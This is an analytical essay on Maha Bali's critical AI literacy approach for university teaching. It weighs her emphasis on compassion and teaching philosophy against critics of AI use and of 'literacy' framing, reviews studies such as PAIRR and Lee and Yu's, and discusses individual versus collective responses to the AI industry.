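In her 2025 slides, Bali asks teachers what they are grieving because of generative AI and what leads students to take shortcuts. She also gives them a "learning/equity matrix" for sorting possible responses to AI by whether they improve or harm learning and whether they are equitable. Her own copy has question marks beside paper exams, oral assessment and AI feedback, and dollar signs beside unconditional use of AI. She tells teachers to fill in their own because the answers depend on context, such as whether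 the university pays for everyone's access to AI.

Bonni Stachowiak, the podcast's host, raised the good objection that a teacher's philosophy might itself be flawed. Some teachers seem to think their job is mainly to catch cheats. Bali replied that her work had always been about changing how teachers think, as well as giving them strategies. So she does not regard all teaching philosophies as equally good. She accepts that teachers with the same values may reach different decisions about AI, but she wants those values to include compassion and equity, which are harder to teach in a workshop than how to rewrite an assignment.

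In the revision, Bali also returns to some of her older work. Her slides cite a 2022 chapter on compassionate learning design that she wrote with Daniela Gachago and Nicola Pallitt, and she said on the podcast that she should have remembered much earlier how important teaching philosophy is. The 2025 slides still cover all five elements of critical AI literacy, but compassion comes first.

Downes welcomed the new direction, although he complained that the slide deck ended abruptly. He agreed that an ethical approach to AI involves learning about more than AI, which he thinks work on AI ethics generally fails to do, and that it will eventually need an ethics of care. But he thought that so much philosophy and ethics had taken Bali "beyond" literacy. He has a point about the label, since compassion is not obviously a literacy, but that is no reason not to ask teachers to have it.

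### What official guidance includes

In *What Do We Mean By “AI Literacy”?*, Davis, Stambler and colleagues (2026) examined how institutions define AI literacy for their staff and students. They collected 20 policies, guidelines and other documents from ten universities and two international organisations, UNESCO and the Digital Education Council. Two or three of the seven researchers independently coded each institution's material, then discussed it until they agreed.

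Some of the critical side of AI literacy has become standard. The researchers found a shared commitment to human oversight and academic integrity, and their themes include bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. But none of the representative codes they list concerns the workers who make AI systems or the power of the companies that own them. Preparing students for work is more prominent. James Madison University's task force, for example, wants to prepare students to use AI in the workforce. It also wants policies to be "just and equitable to all stakeholders", but this standard applies to the university's own rules rather than to the AI industry.

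The study covers only ten universities. Seven of them employ one of the researchers, and nine are in North America. The study reports themes but not how many institutions included each one.

Reading policies for their themes may also make them look more educational than they are. *From compliance to critical AI literacy* (Hauck, 2026) discusses Sam Illingworth's study of British university policies. Illingworth read 19 of them closely and found that a keyword analysis had misclassified 12, which used the language of learning but enforced compliance.

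Individual teachers sometimes go further than their institutions. The University of Pittsburgh lets instructors decide how to approach AI based on their own knowledge and comfort. Jialei Jiang, one of the researchers, teaches writing there and asks students, "Whose language, whose norms, whose imagination is encoded in GenAI's output?" Bali could have asked the same question, but students in other Pittsburgh classes may never hear it. *Students need critical AI literacy* (Angelis, 2026) argues that the university's idea of AI literacy should go beyond functional use.

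Teachers also need time. The University of St. Thomas in Minnesota strongly promotes AI and gives its staff plenty of resources, but Katlynne Davis, who teaches there, says they still lack the time to turn these into "mindful teaching practices". Davis and colleagues propose a "slow pedagogy", in which teachers consider whether, when and for whom AI is useful before they adopt it.

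## Where educators disagree with Bali's approach

Most of the strongest objections to Bali's approach come from people who were arguing with someone else, usually the technology industry or the bodies that write AI literacy standards. Many of them share her concerns. In an earlier post that Downes quotes, Bali said she agreed with all of the critiques on the subject by Audrey Watters, an education technology writer and one of the sharpest critics of AI literacy. These critics differ with Bali over whether people need to use AI, whether "literacy" is the right goal, and how much to leave to individual judgement.

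### Whether critics need to use AI

Bali's main argument for using AI, which she takes from Freire and Shor, is that people need to learn the dominant culture as well as criticise it. For example, a student who grew up speaking a regional dialect needs standard English for job applications, and can learn it while asking who made it the standard. Bali told Teaching in Higher Ed that ordinary schooling teaches people only to follow the dominant culture. Freire and Shor also want oppressed people to learn and criticise their own culture.

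People keep claiming that AI will transform education, and Bali thinks learners can judge such claims better after trying it. She also thinks teachers need to know what AI does, even if they dislike it, because students have access to it anyway. An English teacher similarly argues in an opinion essay for Education Week (2026) that most students use AI sometimes, that nobody can police it, and that humanities classes may have to "fire up Claude and ChatGPT" to teach students to critique them.

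One weakness of the comparison with a dominant culture is that a few companies own the leading chatbots and benefit when schools have students practise on them, whereas nobody owns standard English. How much a student will need AI to earn a living also depends on the job.

Bali's other argument is about her own work. She said that AI's effect on the climate and its exploitation of workers might normally make her avoid a product, but that educational developers, who help academics with their teaching, "don't have the luxury of refusing to learn new things". When someone asked her for a workshop on using AI for literature reviews, she learned six or seven tools, although she doesn't like using AI for that. This is a good reason for her to know the tools, but not for every student to use them, and Bali doesn't claim it is. Her 2023 definition of literacy, quoted in Educators Technology's *Critical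 AI Literacy short Guide for Teachers* (2026), includes knowing "when NOT to use it", and she accepts that some teachers will refuse AI.

Some of the firmest defenders of refusal, the position that educators may or should decline to use generative AI, are at Radboud University in the Netherlands. *Towards Critical Artificial Intelligence Literacies* (Guest, Suarez and van Rooij, 2025) describes ways of thinking that reject the industry's framing of AI. It groups them under conceptual clarity, critical thinking, decoloniality, respect for expertise, and slow science, and does not include skill with chatbots. On the personal website *critical computer*, Guest rejects large language models completely because they displace human labour and deskill people.

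Guest, Suarez and van Rooij also insist that AI must not drive change in education, even good change. They are criticizing the AI industry, but their principle also conflicts with Bali's early advice to change any assignment that ChatGPT could do. Her later advice, to start from teaching philosophy, is much closer to their position.

*Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*, a longer position paper by Guest, Suarez and colleagues, compares the acceptance of AI companies' rhetoric with earlier acceptance of the tobacco and petroleum industries' logic. It rejects the claim that all students need to use AI. The tobacco comparison helps its case, since people could criticise cigarette companies without smoking. But researchers did have to study smokers, and somebody likewise has to study what chatbots produce.

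Using a chatbot may also make people worse at judging it. In *Interactional foundations for critical AI literacies*, Dingemanse (2026) argues that fluent, overconfident answers in a conversational format exploit people's habits of interpretation, and that researchers are as vulnerable as everyone else. If so, some students will finish Bali's exercises more impressed by chatbots than they were before.

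Whether critics need to use AI depends on what they claim about it. In her talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) says that AI still doesn't work as advertised, and that it is a major societal problem whether it works or not. She also says that she mostly doesn't keep up with developments because she is trying to stay offline. That makes her a poor guide to what current models can do, but it does little to weaken her argument about who holds power over them, which she can support with company records and the history of automation.

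### Pushing AI to its limits in 2026

In 2024, Bali said that people who push AI to its limits "will see it break down" and find it less scary than the hype suggests. She admitted she might turn out to be wrong "in 5 years' time or 1 month's time".

Two years later, teachers can no longer safely promise this to a class. The strongest models can do expert work that few students could check, so a student who pushes one hard may reach the limits of his own knowledge before the model's. In *Skill With AI is More About Critical Doing Than Critical Thinking*, Dasey complains that teachers still warn about invented citations while using AI "in 2023 ways". Dasey would still check citations, but hasn't found many fictitious ones lately, because AI research tools now include steps to verify them.

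Asking students to find a chatbot's mistakes can mislead them. A student who sees a free chatbot make a silly mistake may decide that AI in general is weak, and then be unprepared for an employer who uses a much better system. Models still make mistakes, and finding them is useful practice, but a single mistake is poor evidence of how seriously to take the technology.

Looking for bias depends less on the models being weak. The South African researchers found their racial pattern in fluent stories, from models they tested as late as February 2026. Companies could reduce such patterns, so teachers should keep repeating the tests instead of relying on old results.

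Much of the rest of Bali's case, including her concerns about labour, consent and what students learn, would still hold if the models were excellent. She also wants human judgement in university admissions because, she argues, an institution can hold a person accountable for a discriminatory decision but can't hold an AI system accountable, and greater accuracy would not change that. Better models probably strengthen the argument from Freire and Shor, because more jobs will require people to work with AI.

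Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, think critics have paid too much attention to whether language models work. Some critics dismiss the models as "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that string together likely words without understanding, while others soften their criticism whenever the models improve. Ray and Guest would rather ask what kind of work the models do and whom it harms, including women whose labour they displace. Bali asks about harms too, but her advice to push AI until it breaks is out of date because it depends on AI failing.

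### Two attempts to teach criticism through use

The October 2026 study *What does it mean to use AI critically?*, by Hyejeong Lee and Wonjin Yu, examined what students said when they had to justify using AI's suggestions. The participants were 44 volunteers at two universities in the southern United States: 32 master's students on an instructional technology course and 12 undergraduates training to be teachers. They worked on their final projects with help from a chatbot that the research team had built. After receiving a suggestion, they had to choose "Accept" or "Adapt" and write their reasons. Most conversations were short, with a median of three messages from each student.

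Students who adapted suggestions scored about the same as students who accepted them on a measure of how well people evaluate information (1.61 against 1.44, a difference that was not statistically significant). They might seem more critical because they were less satisfied with the chatbot, with an average rating of 4.14 against 4.63. The groups were small (the reported standard errors imply 28 and 16 students), so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in the evaluation scores.

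Lee and Yu conclude that the reasoning behind a decision, not the decision itself, makes a use of AI critical. A student can accept a chatbot's suggestion for a good reason, or change it only to suit an audience. The same should apply to refusal, since one student may decline AI after thinking hard about its drawbacks and another because she fears being accused of cheating. Lee and Yu couldn't explore this in their study because the chatbot had no button for rejecting a suggestion.

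From the students' reasons, Lee and Yu identified eight criteria: accuracy, completeness, relevance, fit with the audience, practicality, creativity, fairness and ethics. The first six mostly concern whether a suggestion would be good for the project. Under the other two, students asked whether suggestions were inclusive or might be unethical. None of the comments Lee and Yu quote mentions data workers, energy use or the companies behind AI. This is partly because the chatbot asked students to judge its suggestions, but that is also what people usually do when they use AI for coursework. A teacher who wants students to think about labour or ownership will probably have to raise those topics.

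The study had no comparison group and did not test students before they used the chatbot. It shows that students can give varied reasons when a system requires them to, but not that using the chatbot made them more critical.

The Peer & AI Review + Reflection project (PAIRR) does raise those wider issues. Anna Mills, Bali's co-author on the metaphors paper, and Carl Whithaus of the University of California, Davis, describe it in #LTHEchat's *Designing for Agency and Critical AI Literacy* (2026). Students discuss the course's AI policy and read about AI before using it. One reading lists the project's concerns about AI, including labour, bias, privacy and the environment, and explains why the project still uses it. Another gives students reasons to prefer their own voice to the polished standard English that AI often promotes.

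Students then write a draft and review one another's work in class before getting feedback from AI. They question the AI feedback and reflect on how it compares with their classmates' feedback. Some teachers, especially online, put the AI feedback first, but Mills and Whithaus recommend starting with people because writing is human communication.

UC Davis developed and tested PAIRR in 2023–24, and the project now works with eight public colleges and universities in California on a $1.5 million grant. The judges of a journal award called it "rigorously tested" and praised it for resisting both technological solutionism and "reactionary refusal". But Mills and Whithaus's description gives no figures for what students learned. They quote one student who now asks AI for feedback instead of letting it edit a paper directly. This is a good example of deciding on an appropriate use, but it is little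 evidence of whether the student understands AI's harms.

Bali has doubts about AI feedback. In the earlier post that Downes quotes, she asked what value feedback from a machine had. By 2024, she accepted that students could seek it on their own, but thought teachers should still give human feedback, with smaller classes or more assistants if teachers lacked time. PAIRR is compatible with this as long as universities don't use it as an excuse for larger classes.

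Neither project shows that students need to use AI, because neither compares using it with teaching that avoids it. Researchers could randomly assign similar classes either to use chatbots or to study printed examples of their output, with the same readings. Some months later, they could test whether students can find bias in new output, explain whom AI harms, and decide whether a task suits AI. The printed examples would probably work well for teaching about bias and harm. They would be much worse for teaching students to write prompts, which people learn mainly by practice.

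### Whether "literacy" is the right goal

Watters, in *"AI Literacy" and the Pedagogy of the Oppressor*, objects to the word "literacy" as a sales pitch. Schools already see literacy as part of their mission, so a consultant can sell them "AI literacy" more safely than "job training", even when the programme is mostly job training in one company's software. Her title inverts Freire's *Pedagogy of the Oppressed*, but she is criticising people who make money from AI in schools, not Bali.

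*Against AI literacy*, the text of a lecture, makes the more basic objection that literacy is about communication and people use AI to avoid communicating. This fairly describes a student who hands in an AI-written essay without reading it, but not the PAIRR student, who has to write a draft, read the feedback and decide what to do about it.

Hendrick, in *Does "AI Literacy" Actually Mean Anything?*, also addresses AI literacy in general. He criticizes a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which includes technical knowledge, skills and "future-ready attitudes". He argues that the technical knowledge belongs to mathematics, statistics and computer science, which schools already know how to teach, and that creating with AI depends on knowing about what one is creating, such as essays or images. He thinks nobody can define, teach or assess the attitudes.

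Hendrick has a similar objection to teaching critical thinking as a separate skill. Drawing on the work of Dan Willingham, he argues that people can think critically only about things they know something about, so a class that discusses AI ethics without understanding how the systems work will learn very little. He wants students to understand AI, but through established subjects.

Bali's own examples strongly support him. A student had to know who the Egyptian ruler Muhammad Ali was to notice that Gemini had pictured the wrong man, and historians spotted that chatbots had credited buildings to people from another age. This is a good argument for teaching critical AI literacy within history or geography rather than only in a general workshop.

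But knowledge isn't always enough. The student who accepted ChatGPT's false description of an Egyptian board game had been in class when the students played it, so she could have recognised the mistake, but she apparently didn't check. In the passage Hendrick quotes, Willingham says that some strategies for monitoring one's own thinking do make critical thinking more likely. Teaching students to check AI's answers against what they already know is a reasonable example, although they still need the knowledge.

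Hendrick's objection to attitudes is harder for Bali to answer. Her "disposition to redress" injustice is more specific than a "future-ready attitude", but a teacher who graded it might only encourage students to sound indignant. Teachers would do better to grade whether students can explain an injustice and propose a plausible remedy, and to hope for the disposition without grading it.

In *AI Literacy: An Exercise in Power-Knowledge*, Lund and Teel (2026) want to keep the word "literacy" but change what it means. They take "power-knowledge" from the philosopher Michel Foucault, who argued that systems of knowledge also exercise power by establishing what people can say and with what authority. A chatbot's answer to a historical question, for instance, reflects which accounts people wrote down, published and put online. Lund and Teel think a literate person should be able to see this even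 when the answer contains no factual error.

They argue that current frameworks train people to be careful consumers of AI. They cite four frameworks, from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO, and the European Commission with the OECD. They say all four cover operating AI, evaluating its output and using it responsibly, but have no substantive treatment of the politics of training data or of taking part in governing AI. They acknowledge that Penn State's framework explicitly addresses equity, labour and democracy, which makes the pattern less uniform than their argument requires. They also suggest that the institutions behind AI literacy courses are typically the ones that create AI systems, but this doesn't fit their examples well, since no AI company published any of the four frameworks.

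Lund and Teel don't cite Bali, but much of what they ask for is already in her definition. Their "contextual use" resembles her concern with appropriate use. Their "critical interrogation" includes asking a chatbot for the dominant view on a disputed question, then a dissenting view, then what is missing from its training data. This exercise would go well with her bias tests, but a chatbot may not be able to identify what its training data lack, so students should check its answer elsewhere. The third part of their proposal, "participatory governance", has no equivalent among Bali's five elements. It includes responding to public consultations, organising workers and giving communities control of their data.

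Bali answers the critics of "literacy" with the word "critical". It gives the skills a purpose that the OECD's definition lacks, and it adds questions about workers and inequality that are missing from Hendrick's list of what students should know. Sano-Franchini likewise argues that a critical approach should include the political and economic history behind AI products. Even Ray and Guest, who consider current teaching of "AI literacy" a symptom of confusion, call critical AI literacy "the only sensible way forward".

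The word "critical" isn't enough by itself, because a company could easily sell a prompting course as critical AI literacy. The best way to judge a course is to look at what its students read and what earns them marks. If they could get full marks without considering who is harmed, Watters's complaint applies, whatever the course is called.

### Individual judgement and collective action

Bali wants students to reach their own conclusions. She lets them try AI for different purposes and report back, and in a class of 20 they disagree about where it helps. Some are angry with it and others are disappointed. She doesn't tell them where to use it because she thinks people learn through dialogue, and a critical pedagogue who dictated the answer would repeat the kind of teaching that Freire opposed.

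Bali discusses her doubts about where this leads in *The Paradox of Critical Pedagogy on AI*, a post of November 4, 2026. Downes (2026), in a comment with the same title, describes her as being of two minds. She feels she must support others in reaching their own conclusions "rather than try to enforce my own", but she also lists the problems of AI again and would like to see collective action. She writes that this is difficult because "we can't get everyone to agree on one thing", as AI's harms and benefits vary by discipline and by user.

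The case for collective action is that many of these problems are too big for individuals to solve. A student who decides not to use ChatGPT doesn't change her university's contract with OpenAI, and may still find AI built into the software her course requires. Bali herself has said that companies are adding AI to people's tools mostly against their will. Guest and colleagues ask how academics can stop AI companies from having so much power, and Public Books' *Four Frictions* (2025) calls for resistance to the industry's "ongoing capture of higher education". There is some sign of a movement. Higdon (2026), in *Big Tech Is Turning Your Kids Into Idiots*, cites a November New York Times report on faculty and students who are increasingly fed up with the rapid integration of AI.

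The best argument for individual judgement is that a common rule can hurt people whose circumstances its supporters didn't consider. A complete ban would have taken ChatGPT away from Gupta's multilingual student, and a requirement to use AI would be unfair to students who object to it on principle.

It is also unclear which values a movement should adopt. In a comment on Guest, Suarez and van Rooij, Downes says they address "the symptoms rather than the problem", and that critical AI literacies could equally well be built on gender equality, peace or ecological thinking. He is right that their list is only one of many possible. But people often campaign together for different reasons. For example, an environmentalist and a trade unionist could oppose the same contract.

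Bali may therefore be asking for more agreement than collective action needs. Teachers who disagree about chatbots in essays could still jointly demand that their university publish its AI contracts, keep people in charge of admissions, and let staff and students opt out. One person can't make these decisions alone, but a student and a teacher can usually decide between them whether the student should use AI to plan an essay. An opt-out also protects individual judgement, because students can't refuse AI if the university has made it compulsory.

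Part of this dispute is about values, which no experiment will resolve. But researchers could find out whether students who reach their own conclusions in class later act on the injustices they discussed, such as by joining a campaign or responding to a consultation. If hardly any do, Bali would have good reason to teach collective action directly, perhaps by having a class examine its own university's AI contract and write to the people who signed it.
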